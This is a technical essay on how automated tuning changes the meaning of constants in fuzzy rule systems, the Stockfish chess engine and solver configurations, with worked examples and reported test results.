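An index of 1 means nothing has changed, and 0 means at least one peak has reached its limit or a triangle has lost its shape completely. For a program with many words, δ, γ and ρ each take the worst value among all the words. One badly distorted word therefore lowers the index even if all the others are unchanged.

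The limits on movement help a reader even without the index. When the words start out evenly spaced, as in the cooling system, the peaks of "high" and "extreme" can meet at 7.5 but never cross, so the words stay in order. A temperature of 5 degrees, which had full membership in "high" before tuning, keeps a membership of at least 0.5. A reader can rely on both facts without looking at the tuned constants. The meanings can still change a lot, since the same temperature's membership in "extreme" can rise from 0 to 0.5.

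### Searching for accuracy and legibility together

An index like this can also guide the search itself. Gacto and colleagues made it a second objective, so the search optimized for both low error and a high index. Such a search keeps a set of solutions, none of which is worse than another on both measures, and a person chooses among them afterwards. This means nobody has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for legibility.

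Gacto and colleagues tested this on nine real-world regression problems, in which a program predicts a number. An automatic method derived the starting rules from data. Evenly spaced triangles defined the words, with five for each variable in the smaller problems and three in the larger ones. A problem about electrical maintenance has five variables including the output, so the search had 75 constants to set. Each method ran 30 times per problem, with six random starts on each of five divisions of the data, and each run could score 100,000 candidates.

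The search with both objectives did better on the index than the search for accuracy alone, and even its most accurate solutions had a lower error on test data. It was also better on both measures in a statistical comparison across the nine problems. This is surprising, because a search for accuracy alone should be at least as accurate. Gacto and colleagues argue that so many interacting constants are hard to search, and that the second objective helps by keeping the candidates more varied. But the two searches also used different evolutionary algorithms, with populations of 200 and 61, so the index may not explain all of the improvement.

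In an example from the electrical maintenance problem, Gacto and colleagues report that the most legible solution, with an index close to 1, had about 37% less test error than the untuned rules, even though tuning had hardly changed the words' definitions.

Results improved further when the search could also delete rules and had a third objective of keeping the number of rules small. This version had a lower test error than every other method in the comparison and preserved the words' meanings better than tuning alone. This may be partly because a search that can't delete a bad rule can only offset its errors by shifting the meanings of words that good rules also use.

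*Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs* (Galende, Gacto and colleagues, 2014) reports how much meaning the most accurate programs lose. In one set of experiments on nine problems, the words' index started at 1.00 and averaged 0.56 in the most accurate solutions, even though keeping it high was one of the search's objectives. None of the three measurements can be lower than the cube of the index, so an index of 0.56 guarantees only that δ is at least 0.18, which means some peak may have moved as much as 82% of the way to its limit.

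Accepting slightly lower accuracy recovers some of this. On the electrical maintenance problem, the most accurate solutions had an average index of 0.54 and cut the untuned test error by 72%. A compromise solution from the middle of the collection had an index of 0.61, with a test error only 1.6% higher than theirs.

### A faithful copy of what?

The index measures distance from the starting definitions, so it is meaningful only if those definitions are. Gacto and colleagues state this assumption and recommend that an expert supply the definitions where possible. In their experiment, they started with evenly spaced triangles instead. They label the five words l1 to l5 in their plots and explain that an expert would determine the meanings. A high index in those results therefore shows only that the triangles are still nearly evenly spaced, not that anybody would call the values under l4 "high".

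The index penalizes improvements to a poor starting definition. Suppose a programmer spaces three words evenly over a clinical thermometer's range of 34 to 42°C, so "normal" peaks at 38. A search that then moves the whole triangle down one degree, to peak at 37, corrects an obvious mistake, but δ drops to 0.5 and the index falls from 1 to 0.79, almost as low as for the distorted "high" in the cooling system.

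There is still a case for measuring distance from an expert's definition. Gacto Colorado (2010) observes in the doctoral thesis *Optimización Evolutiva Multi-Objetivo de Medidas de Complejidad e Interpretabilidad Semántica* that the field has not fully accepted any absolute measure of meaning, because interpretability depends heavily on the problem and on the people who read the rules. What counts as a high temperature differs between a furnace and a fridge, and no formula can settle it. If an expert has already defined the term, staying close to that definition is a sensible aim.

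Because the index uses worst cases, it also doesn't show how many words have changed. An index of 0.77 could mean that one word out of fifty has changed or that all fifty have. The index for a whole program can also be lower than for any word in it, because δ, γ and ρ may each come from a different word. If one word has moved (δ of 0.6) and another has only changed in area (ρ of 0.6), each scores 0.84 by itself, but the program scores 0.71.

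The experiments by Gacto and by Galende and their colleagues measured errors, rules and triangles, but did not test readers. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by showing people the tuned sentences, asking them where "high" begins and ends, and comparing their answers with the tuned triangle. People's answers might differ from one another by more than the tuning moved the triangle, in which case an index of 0.77 would not be a concern.

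### Words that are right and rules that are wrong

Galende and colleagues proposed a second index, the Rule Meaning Index, to detect a fault that GM3M cannot. A rule can misdescribe the program even when its words are good, because other rules can apply at the same time and outweigh it. For each rule, they set the inputs to values that fully satisfy its conditions, run the whole program, and score how well the output fits the rule's conclusion. The index is the lowest of these scores.

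Suppose "wide" in the cooling system is the triangle (60, 80, 100). At 10 degrees, the untuned program opened the valve to 80%, which is fully "wide", so the rule for extreme temperatures scored 1. The tuned program opens it to 65%, whose membership in "wide" is only 0.25. The drop comes entirely from tuning "high", a word the rule doesn't contain. GM3M for the same change is still fairly high, at 0.77.

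The two indexes can also move in opposite directions. On the plastic strength and earthquake problems, Galende and colleagues' untuned rules had a perfect GM3M of 1.00 but a Rule Meaning Index of 0.00, meaning that at least one rule in each program had a conclusion that did not match the program's output at all. Over the nine problems, the figures for the most accurate solutions imply that the average Rule Meaning Index rose from 0.48 to 0.64 while GM3M fell from 1.00 to 0.56, so the rules described the program's behavior better even though their words had drifted from their original meanings. Both indexes were objectives of the search, which also cut the average number of rules from 72 to 25, so tuning the words was not the only cause.

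Other measures can be computed without the starting definitions. Several assess *distinguishability*, or how clearly two words differ in the values they cover. One is the highest degree to which both words apply to any single value. The higher it is, the more likely a reader is to confuse the words. In the cooling system, tuning raises it from 0.50 to 0.64 for "high" and "extreme", and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 for "normal" and "high".

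Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, build a measure of this kind into training. Their method uses gradients rather than black-box search. It alternates between adjusting the words to reduce the error and pushing neighbouring words towards a chosen separation. Combining the two goals into one weighted score can miss some of the best compromises, whatever the weights. In about 5,000 training runs on nine datasets, the method consistently reached the chosen separation and stayed competitive on accuracy. But the words start as clusters that an algorithm finds in the data, so they may end up clearly distinct without any of them matching what an operator means by "high". The formula for separation also combines the difference in position with the difference in width, so two words centred on the same value can count as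 distinct if their widths differ enough.

Other measures concern the rules as a set. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* uses two of them as objectives alongside accuracy: the average number of rules that apply at once, which indicates how much work it takes to trace a decision, and how well the rules satisfy certain laws of logic. Galende and colleagues also list *cointension*, the agreement between a rule's formal meaning and the meaning a reader takes from its words. Cointension comes closest to what the test of name requires, but it can't be calculated from the triangles alone because it depends on what the words mean to people.

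### Weights and qualifiers

A search can also leave the words unchanged and give each rule a weight. The program then multiplies the degree to which a rule applies by the rule's weight before it takes the average. *A Mechanism to Improve the Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Systems* (Márquez, Márquez and Peregrín, 2012) reviews a dispute over whether this is better than redefining the words. Nauck and Kruse object that changes to the membership functions could replace the weights, so a weight is a hidden redefinition. Ishibuchi and Nakashima reply that a weight can be read as the strength of a rule, and that the words keep their meanings.

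The cooling system partly supports both views. With the original definitions of the words and a weight of 0.5 on the rule for extreme temperatures, the valve opens to 46% at 8 degrees, close to the 48% that came from redefining "high". But at 10 degrees it still opens to 80%, because only one rule applies there and its weight cancels out. The weighted program therefore does what a reader would expect from its rules at the peak of each word, and departs from them only between peaks. The weight is also printed next to the rule it affects, where a reader will see it.

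Halving all the rule weights in a program changes no output, as with the three constants of the message filter, so a weight of 0.5 is not evidence that a rule is half as reliable as it could be. Márquez and colleagues simplify weighted programs by deleting rules whose weights are close to 0. They also drop any weight close to 1 but keep its rule, because they consider such a rule important enough not to need a weight. This makes the rules easier to read, but a program with all its weights halved would have no weights close to 1 to drop.

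Casillas and colleagues offer a way to show the change in the wording of the rule. Their search can attach "very" or "more-or-less" to a word in a particular rule. "Very" always squares the degree to which the word applies, and "more-or-less" always takes its square root. At 4 degrees, "high" applies to degree 0.80, "very high" to 0.64 and "more-or-less high" to 0.89. The peak and feet of the triangle don't move. The search has only three options for each word in each rule, so it can't fit the data as closely as it could by moving the points freely, but a reader can see every change it makes. However, Casillas and colleagues combine the qualifiers with ordinary tuning of the triangles, so their finished programs contain hidden changes as well as visible ones.

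For programs in which every rule has its own triangles and no words, Galende and colleagues suggest giving each triangle the nearest word from a reference set, together with its index. A condition might then read "x1 is M 0.545", where M means medium. The same notation would work for tuned words. A reader who saw "If temperature is high (0.77)" would at least know to look up the definition, though printing the numbers (1, 6, 12) would take no more space and give the reader more information.

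### Settling the words before the search

An engineer can prevent some of the damage instead of measuring it. *Highly interpretable linguistic knowledge bases optimization* describes a search that keeps a "strong fuzzy partition" throughout, meaning that the membership degrees of all the words for a variable add up to 1 at every value. The cooling system had this property at first, but after tuning, the memberships at 8 degrees add up to 1.27. With triangles, this constraint puts each foot directly under the neighbouring word's peak, so a reader who knows where the peaks are knows all the definitions. Five words then have five constants instead of fifteen.

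*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner (2025)* gets a similar guarantee from the way it encodes the constants. Each word is a trapezoid, with a flat top instead of a peak. The encoding stores the points of neighbouring words together, so every setting the search can try keeps "low" below "medium" below "high" and leaves no value without a word. Order and coverage are part of the structure, so the search needs no penalty to enforce them and a reader can rely on them without examining the result. The guarantee covers nothing else, and "high" may still begin at a value that no expert would choose.

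The strictest option is not to tune the words at all. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) do this in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, which models a water treatment process that draws water through a membrane. They warn that unrestrained optimization can shift expert users' "understanding of linguistic fuzzy sets beyond comprehension". They use knowledge of the process to reduce the inputs to three, give each one the words low, medium and high, and fix the definitions before any fitting. Of the 27 possible rules, they delete those that hardly ever apply, then fit only the conclusions of the rest to the data. They report accuracy comparable to that of models whose words come from clusters in the data.

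The fixed words are again evenly spaced over each input's range, even though the measurements are bunched towards the low end and the method lets experts move the words. Each rule's conclusion is now a formula with three weights and a constant instead of a word, so a model with all 27 rules has up to 108 fitted numbers. An operator can see exactly when a rule applies, but can't take the sign or size of a weight in its conclusion as a fact about the membrane, because neighbouring rules overlap much as the two link counts did.

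## Stockfish, a chess program with constants tuned by self-play

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. Volunteers develop it in public, tune its constants by playing versions of it against each other, and publish test results with almost every change. They measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match. A lead of 2 points gives an expected score of about 50.3%, and a lead of 60 gives about 58.5%.

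For most of Stockfish's history, people could read both of its main parts. The *evaluation function* scored a position without looking ahead, by adding up terms for things chess players talk about, such as material, mobility, passed pawns and king safety. The *search* looks ahead, and it needs rules for choosing which lines to follow because there are too many to follow them all. Stockfish's documentation describes three kinds of rule. Pruning drops a line, a reduction examines it less deeply, and an extension examines it more deeply. Depth is counted in plies, where one ply is one player's move. At depth 50, the rules leave about 1.5 moves per ply on average, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal.

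A neural network took over most of the evaluation in 2020, and the developers deleted the hand-written version in 2023. The search rules are still hand-written and contain well over a hundred constants.

### Moving every constant at once

The developers tune with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA*, introduced it to game programmers and tried it on a poker program, where the plain version made no progress with the resources they gave it and only a refined version worked. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the step that Fishtest, the project's network of volunteers' computers, repeats thousands of times:

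```
for each constant: toss a coin for its sign, +1 or -1
version A: move every constant by  sign * c
version B: move every constant by -sign * c
play two games, A against B
for each constant: add  sign * c * r * (A's wins - A's losses)
```

Each constant has its own shift, c, and r is a small fraction. Suppose three constants are 100, 40 and 12, with shifts of 10, 4 and 2, and r is 0.002. The coin flips give plus, minus, plus, so version A has 110, 36 and 14, and version B has 90, 44 and 10. If A wins one game and draws the other, the new values are 100.02, 39.992 and 12.004. Both c and r shrink during the run so that the values settle.

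One result isn't enough to tell which of the three shifts helped, or whether any did. But if a constant works better at a higher value, the winning version will have the higher value slightly more often than the losing one. The other constants are shifted up or down at random, so their effects cancel out over many games. SPSA can therefore tune thirty constants with the same two games per step that it needs for one.

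The method is also noisy. *Stockfish's Tuning Method* (Kiiski, 2011) describes a forerunner that randomizes both the size and the sign of each shift. Kiiski tuned 7 to 35 constants at a time over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games, and credits the method with a gain of 40 to 70 Elo. In his example with one constant, the value is 100, the shift is 20, and each win moves the value by 0.04. He advises choosing a shift large enough that the two versions differ by at least 1 to 3 Elo.

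Suppose the difference is 2 Elo and half of 50,000 games are draws. The better version then wins about 290 more games than it loses, which moves the constant by about 12 in the right direction. Chance typically moves it by about 6 in either direction. A constant that has no effect on strength moves only by chance, so it could easily finish at 94 or 106. A reader can't tell from the finished program whether a constant moved by chance or because the change improved play.

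Kiiski observed this in practice. The important constants approach their best values while the others take what he calls "a random walk". Once the important ones stop improving, the drift of the others weakens the program, so somebody has to stop the run at a suitable moment. The final digits of a constant therefore depend partly on when that person stopped the run.

Kiiski's method for tuning large tables of numbers also helps a reader. The old evaluation used tables that gave each piece a bonus for each square of the board, and changing one entry affected strength too little for any search to detect. Kiiski therefore tuned two numbers per table, one that adds the same amount to every entry and one that scales every entry by the same percentage. A search limited to these two numbers can't adjust one square separately from the rest, and the squares keep the order that the author gave them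 unless the scaling is so extreme that it reverses the signs. Kiiski chose this method for its results, but it also preserves meaning, much as some encodings of fuzzy rules do by keeping "low" below "medium".

His later script, *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine* (zamar), uses SPSA proper. It replaces the measured error in the textbook formula with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The suggested shift is 4 hundredths of a pawn for constants in the evaluation, and larger for constants that hardly affect the result.

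### The acceptance test

Before the values from an SPSA run are adopted, a version of the program that uses them has to beat the current version in a separate match, which Fishtest runs as a sequential probability ratio test. A typical test compares two hypotheses, that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 Elo. As results come in, Fishtest updates the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the second hypothesis to their probability under the first. It accepts the change at +2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. These thresholds come from the natural logarithm of 19, or 95% divided by 5%, so each kind of mistake has a probability of about 5%. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains that the number of games isn't fixed in advance because stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough saves games.

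The match tests the new values only as a set. If a run changes thirty constants, and five improve the program while the other twenty-five drift, the set can still pass. A successful test is good evidence that the new version is stronger, but very weak evidence that any particular constant should have changed.

Developers also use the test to remove code. To test a simplification, they set the two hypotheses to a loss of 1.75 Elo and a gain of 0.25, so a change can pass without making the program stronger. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260517-1851*, reports a simpler formula for one of the reductions. The simplified version passed after winning 77,955 and losing 78,027 of the 307,728 longer games. Few tuned programs have a comparable procedure for removing unnecessary complexity. SpamAssassin's score file, for example, has hundreds of entries, and the tuning sets their sizes but doesn't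 identify which ones the filter could do without.

### Reading the 2025 source code

One rule in the 2025 Stockfish source corrects the neural network's evaluation using errors that the program has noticed earlier. After searching a position, the program compares the result with the quick evaluation it started from. It records the difference under several headings: the arrangement of the pawns, the minor pieces (knights and bishops), each side's pieces other than pawns, and the recent moves. In a new position that matches some of these, it adds a correction. With the variable names spelled out, the formula is:

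```
correction = ( 7685 * pawns
             + 7495 * minor_pieces
             + 9144 * (white_pieces + black_pieces)
             + 6469 * recent_moves ) / 131072
```

If the records hold 200 for pawns, −100 for minor pieces, 50 for each side's pieces and 100 for recent moves, the weighted sum is 2,348,800. Dividing by 131,072 and dropping the fraction gives 17, so an evaluation of 40 becomes 57. Anyone can trace this calculation for one position, but tracing how Stockfish chose a move is harder, because it can evaluate millions of positions per second and the rules determine which positions it looks at.

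Comparing the weights directly is misleading because another function multiplies each new error before recording it, by 111/128 for pawns, 146/128 for minor pieces, 162/128 for other pieces and 143/128 for recent moves. For an error that enters a nearly empty record, the two multipliers combine to give effective weights of about 6,660 for pawns, 8,550 for minor pieces, 11,570 for each side's pieces and 7,230 for recent moves. Pawns therefore have the lowest effective weight, although their weight in the code is the second highest, at 7,685 against 7,495 for minor pieces. A search could also raise one multiplier and lower the other with little effect on play, so neither number is well determined by itself.

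Some starting values have even less effect. Before a game, the program fills the pawn record with 6 and the recent-moves record with 5. Together these contribute 6 × 7,685 + 5 × 6,469, or 78,455, which gives zero when divided by 131,072 and rounded down. The two values therefore add nothing to the evaluation until other errors build up, and there is no chess reason behind the 6 for a reader to find.

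The search rules give reductions in 1,024ths of a ply. For example, when the best move known so far is a capture, a move that isn't a capture gets an extra reduction of 1,171, or 1.14 plies. A person writing the rule by hand would probably have put "one ply less".

The test of name is harder to pass here because separate lines adjust the same total, the reduction in search depth. One line adds 979 for positions that belong or once belonged to the expected line of play, and the comment beside it says that it increases the reduction. Further down, another line subtracts at least 2,381 for the same positions. The program uses the total before this subtraction to decide which moves to prune, and the total after it to decide how deeply to search the rest. A reader who stopped at the first comment would conclude that Stockfish searches these positions less deeply, but the two lines together make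 it search them at least 1.37 plies more deeply. Two other lines subtract 32 and 34 for each move the program has already tried. The search depth depends only on their sum, 66, and the split between them affects only the pruning.

A comment can also contradict the code. A function that estimates how much risk to take uses the constant 644,800, but the formula in a comment further down the function has 345,600. The comment describes the expression as "multiplied by some constant", so it may never have been meant to match exactly.

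The rules for managing time contain both kinds of constant. If only one move is legal, the program searches for at most 500 milliseconds, and a comment gives the reason as "for a better viewer experience". A few lines later, the code stops the search early if it has completed depth 10, used more than 65.40% of its planned time, and devoted at least 97.056% of the positions examined to the best move. The purpose is clear, since searching further is of little use when nearly all the work already goes into one move. But nothing in the file explains why the limit is 97.056 rather than 97, or shows whether a search or a person chose it. Changing it to 97 would affect only the rare cases in which the share falls between 97% and 97.056%.

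A reader can best predict the program's behavior where the code sets an explicit limit. The code caps the corrected evaluation just short of the range reserved for wins looked up in endgame tables, and the early stopping rule can't take effect before depth 10. A reader can rely on both limits without knowing anything about the tuning. Predicting which good moves the program will overlook is much harder. Stockfish's documentation acknowledges that heavy pruning makes the program miss some short checkmates until it reaches a high depth, although a plain search would have found them sooner.

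### Values for long games

A comment at the top of the file marks certain values as "Scalers". Their effect changes with the length of the game, and the developers optimised them for games with at least 180 seconds a side plus 1.8 seconds per move. According to the comment, anyone who changes them or adds a similar condition has to test in games of that length. The increase of 979 is one of these values, and a developer noted beside it that a "smaller or even negative value is better for short time controls".

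So even the sign of this constant depends on how long the program has to search. The value applies only to this program playing at one speed, so a reader can't take it as a fact about chess or about which positions deserve attention. Like the comment "slope fitted on x = 1 to 4" for the simple machine, the note gives the condition under which the value holds. An editor can use it to choose which test to run, but it doesn't explain why 979 is better than 900.

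In November 2025 the developers retuned the search constants after switching to a new neural network. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656*, reports four tests of the retuned constants. The Elo figures below are rough estimates from the wins and losses, and stopping a test as soon as it passes tends to exaggerate the gain.

| Length of game | Games | Wins | Losses | Approximate gain | Result |
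|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 108,320 | 27,616 | 27,719 | −0.3 Elo | failed |
| Long | 43,272 | 11,117 | 10,788 | +2.6 Elo | passed |
| Very long | 22,714 | 5,840 | 5,581 | +4.0 Elo | passed |
| Very long, several processor threads | 11,868 | 3,142 | 2,896 | +7.2 Elo | passed |

Anyone who tested only short games would have rejected these values. A tune from May 2026 has the same pattern. It passed two tests in extremely long games but lost an estimated 1.5 ± 1.5 Elo in short ones (FauziAkram, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949*).

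A developer who replaces one part of Stockfish has to expect that any constant fitted to the old part may need retuning. Many of the margins in the search rules are measured in units of evaluation. The razoring rule, for example, gives up on a full search when the evaluation is more than 461 + 315 × depth² units below the score the position has to beat. If a new network spreads its evaluations differently, the same 461 can make the rule give up too rarely or too often, even though nobody has changed the rule.

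Monroe also summarised the main changes in the retune as "more aggressive corrections, futility pruning, and extensions". (Futility pruning drops moves that seem unable to raise the score to the level needed.) This summary is much more useful than a list of old and new numbers because it describes groups of constants that moved in a common direction. However, it is Monroe's interpretation of the differences, and the tests don't show that those three changes produced the gain. Checking that would require resetting each group to its old values and replaying the match, a kind of ablation that researchers use to compare two configurations of a solver.

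### Switching off one rule at a time

The developers have tested the search rules themselves by disabling them one at a time. *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (VandeVondele, 2018) describes 60,000 short games between each reduced version and the complete program, with a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo. The program was about 2 Elo weaker without razoring and about 60 Elo weaker without singular extensions, which search a move more deeply when it seems much better than every alternative.

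Singular extensions matter about thirty times as much as razoring, whose contribution is barely distinguishable from zero, but developers can learn this only by playing games. In the code, the two rules look equally important, and both make sense in chess terms. VandeVondele added the results to the code as comments to point developers to promising places for improvement or simplification. He cautioned that only the broad trends were valuable, not the details, and that nobody should recompute the figures more than once a year. *Dev Builds » 20180418-1717* (VandeVondele, 2018) extended the measurements to the separate steps of the rules for reducing later moves. By 2025, the source no longer gave a figure for either razoring or singular extensions.

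Such a figure measures what a rule adds when all the others are present, which can be much less than it would add without them. Razoring abandons positions that look hopeless, and futility pruning discards quiet moves that look unable to rescue a bad position. If razoring is removed, futility pruning may still avoid much of the same search. The 2 Elo would then be the loss from removing razoring alone, and removing both rules could lower the rating by far more than the sum of their separate figures. VandeVondele's tests changed one feature at a time, so they can't show whether this happens.

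An ablation also leaves the other constants unchanged, although a search tuned them to work with the removed rule. Part of the measured loss may come from this mismatch, and retuning could recover that part. In the message filter, it took retuning after the deletion to show that one of the two link counts was redundant.

Removals in Stockfish don't always last. In August 2025, Chaly put back a term that a developer had recently simplified away (*Dev Builds » 20250804-1258*). It increases the reduction at a certain kind of position when the program has no remembered best move. In the 2025 source, a term that fits this description is worth 1,038, or just over one ply. The removal and the return could both have passed their tests for either of two reasons, and the code doesn't show which. Other constants could have changed in between and made the term useful, or it could have been worth a fraction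 of an Elo all along, since a simplification test often lets a loss that small through.

### Tuning twice to see which values return

Tuning the same program several times from different starting values is a more direct way to find out which constants are meaningful. If a constant ends near 110 whether it starts at 60 or 140, the games determine its value, and a reader can reasonably look for an explanation. If it ends at a different value each time and the program is equally strong, there is no particular value to explain. The test requires no knowledge of what the constant does.

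The runs need different starting points because SPSA begins from a value that already works and takes very small steps, so a constant with no effect might drift by only 6 in a whole run. Ten runs from 100 would then all end fairly near 100, and the constant would look well determined. Stockfish's successive retunes are a poor substitute for the same reason, and because the program changes between them. If a value changed from one year to the next, the cause may be a new network or only drift.

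A simpler check is to change one constant at a time and see whether playing strength changes. In the forum thread *Double levers*, a contributor named Uri proposed tuning only the constants where a 20% change in either direction makes a significant difference to playing strength. This would take many games. In another thread, *How many games do you use in order to tune one parameter*, a contributor named bob estimated that measuring 1 Elo takes well over 100,000 games, so testing a hundred constants in both directions would take at least 20 million. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Going by VandeVondele's figures, measuring the effect of a change to the 97.056% limit to within 0.1 Elo would take about 19 million games for that one constant.

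Changing constants one at a time can also miss the effects of their combinations, which in sloppy models matter more than the individual values. For example, the lines that subtract 32 and 34 might each seem unimportant when tested alone, even if their sum mattered a great deal.

### Few terms can do the work of many

The mathematician Ingo Althöfer proved in 1993 that for any evaluation function that is a weighted sum of many terms, some small subset of those terms, with the right weights, is almost as good as the whole. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* quotes his summary of the result.

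An argument from random sampling makes this plausible. An opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Similarly, one can draw an evaluation's terms at random, choosing those with large weights more often, and use the average of the drawn terms to estimate the full sum. The error depends on the number of terms drawn and hardly at all on the total number.

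This is encouraging for anyone who wants a program short enough to understand, but it makes the long version harder to interpret, because different draws give different subsets of terms and many of them will do about equally well. If a subset includes king safety and mobility, that doesn't prove they were the reasons for the full program's judgements, since another subset without them might have matched it too. The theorem also allows new weights for the remaining terms, while a simple ablation keeps the old ones. It covers only weighted sums, so it doesn't guarantee that the search rules, which interact in more complicated ways, can be shortened like this.

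### The end of the hand-written evaluation

In August 2020, Stockfish announced a neural network small and fast enough to replace the evaluation function inside the search. According to the announcement, experts wrote the older function by hand using chess concepts, and developers tested and tuned it on Fishtest. The network was about 93 Elo stronger in 60,000 short games. The gap later widened to about 250 Elo, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A gap of that size corresponds to an expected score of about 81% for the network.

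The developers kept the old evaluation in the program for five more releases but stopped improving it. They explained its removal in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. They had hoped to get new inputs for the network or new ideas for the search from the code, but had not. By then the program used the old evaluation only when one side had so much more material that the game was nearly decided, because in those positions its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each.

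A commenter in *About removal of classical evaluation* argued that the removal should have failed the project's rules for simplifications. That is probably right under the bounds developers used in 2026, since a true loss of 1.7 Elo or more is very close to the loss the test is meant to reject. The maintainers accepted the loss because they no longer wanted to maintain so much code for so little strength. Shorter replacements soon followed. In September 2023 Stéphane Nicolet added a function for quick evaluations that counts only material, and Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, introduced a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. Most of the old evaluation's terms had been unnecessary, at least for lopsided positions.

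### Whether the old evaluation explained chess

After the removal, users argued about what the readable version had been good for. In the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Soszynski (2023) asked what the 11 July change had done to the option to turn the network off. The main critic in the thread was amchess (2023), who develops ShashChess, a program derived from Stockfish. He argued that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors, such as mobility, space, threats and king safety, which correspond to ideas in traditional strategy books and to the elements of play described by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. He said players could compare its assessment of a position with the network's to see where human understanding ended. He also said a programmer could switch factors off to imitate a weaker player's thinking, whereas Stockfish's handicap mode just makes random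 mistakes. He added that many grandmasters he knew found the comparison useful.

The strongest replies came from syzygy (2023), in the same thread, who had never heard anyone call the hand-written evaluation human-like and thought it had always produced typical computer play. He also pointed out that the standard program had never let users adjust the factors, so ShashChess needed its own version of the code anyway, and that the old versions were still available. If the network wins by breaking old strategic principles, he wrote, students of the game can rewrite the textbooks. Later in the thread, Althoff suggested that a human-like opponent could instead be made by training a network on games by players of the desired strength.

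Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different properties. The names in the old evaluation corresponded to ideas in chess books, and a reader could see that a position scored well mainly because of, say, its passed pawns, which is a better explanation than the network gives. But the size of each term came from tuning for wins in a program that looks dozens of plies ahead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, one advantage of black-box tuning is that it takes the interaction between search and evaluation into account. If the search tends to overlook slow attacks on the king, for example, tuning can compensate by giving king safety more weight. A student who copied that weight would learn something about what Stockfish's search misses but very little about king safety. Nobody in the thread offered a test of whether players had learned more from the named terms than from the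 network's best moves.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless used named terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation function to represent human chess concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a study of a neural network that had learned chess entirely by playing itself. They tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the value of each term, and of other concepts they had coded themselves, from the network's internal activity. This worked for many concepts, and the recovery improved during training.

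Stockfish 8's king safety value includes tuned constants, so a successful match shows that the network contains information about that particular number, which may differ from what a chess teacher means by a safe king. Using a plain count instead, such as how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, would remove tuned constants from the comparison.

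## Solvers and machine-learning pipelines set by automatic configuration

The constants in Stockfish's search rules are deep in its source code, and few are documented. Solvers, which are programs for hard combinatorial problems such as planning deliveries or checking software for errors, usually have a manual that names and describes every setting. Users can choose which part of a problem the solver tackles first, how often it restarts, and how much it simplifies the problem beforehand. The best settings differ from one kind of problem to another, so many users rely on *automatic configuration*, in which a program called a *configurator* searches for good settings.

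AutoML applies the same idea to machine learning, where the search may also choose the learning method and the data preparation steps. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, analysed one such system, Auto-WEKA, which has 768 settings.

A configurator can only pick from the documented options, so each setting keeps its meaning and passes the test of name more easily than fuzzy words did. If the search sets a restart interval to 100, the solver still restarts as the manual describes. But no manual explains why the search chose a particular combination of settings. CPLEX, a commercial solver with 76 settings, has about 10⁴⁷ possible configurations.

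### How a configurator chooses

The user supplies the solver, the allowed values of each setting, a set of training problems and a score, often the average running time. SMAC, a widely used configurator, does a Bayesian search, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the score from the settings. It abandons poor configurations after a few runs and gives promising ones more runs.

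An older configurator, ParamILS, makes small changes to the best configuration it has found. *ParamILS* (2014) reports that separate runs often found configurations of quite different quality, and that users can reasonably keep the one with the best training score. The chosen values therefore depend partly on chance.

Either way, the user gets a list of settings, many of them different from the defaults. Several methods try to explain the list afterwards.

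### From the default to the tuned version, one setting at a time

Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, change the default configuration into the tuned one step by step. In each round they try every remaining change separately and keep the one that helps most.

A made-up scheduling program has four settings: the order in which it places jobs, whether it repairs bad schedules, how often it restarts, and the size of its cache. It takes 100 seconds with the default settings and 20 with the tuned ones. Each row below gives the running time after switching one more setting to its tuned value and keeping the earlier changes.

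| Round | Order | Repair | Restarts | Cache | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 99 | 101 | 100 | order |
| 2 | | 39 | 41 | 40 | repair |
| 3 | | | 20 | 39 | restarts |
| 4 | | | | 20 | cache |

The job order saves 60 seconds, repair saves 1, restarts save 19 and the cache saves nothing, so a reader can return the cache to its default and ignore it. The split between repair and restarts is misleading because neither does much without the other, and whichever comes second gets nearly all the credit. If restarts had come first, the method would have credited repair with saving 21 seconds and restarts with adding 1.

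The example needs ten measurements, and 25 changed settings need up to 325, each over the whole set of problems. Fawcett and Hoos reduce the number of runs by dropping a candidate as soon as it is statistically worse than another. They also run the analysis backwards, from the tuned version to the default, because choosing the best single change at each step can miss a better sequence.

They applied this to SPEAR, which solves logical formulas, to CPLEX, and to LPG, which plans sequences of actions. ParamILS had tuned each in ten runs of 48 processor hours. The scores below are average running times in seconds on problems not used in the tuning. Every failure to finish within 300 seconds counts as 3,000 seconds.

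| Solver and problems | Settings | Changed | Default | After one change | Fully tuned | Share of gain from one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, software checking | 26 | 21 | 569.6 | 1.80 | 1.32 | 99.9% |
| CPLEX, wildlife corridors | 76 | 20 | 471.7 | 63.1 | 5.41 | 87.6% |
| LPG, depots | 66 | 22 | 38.1 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 97.7% |
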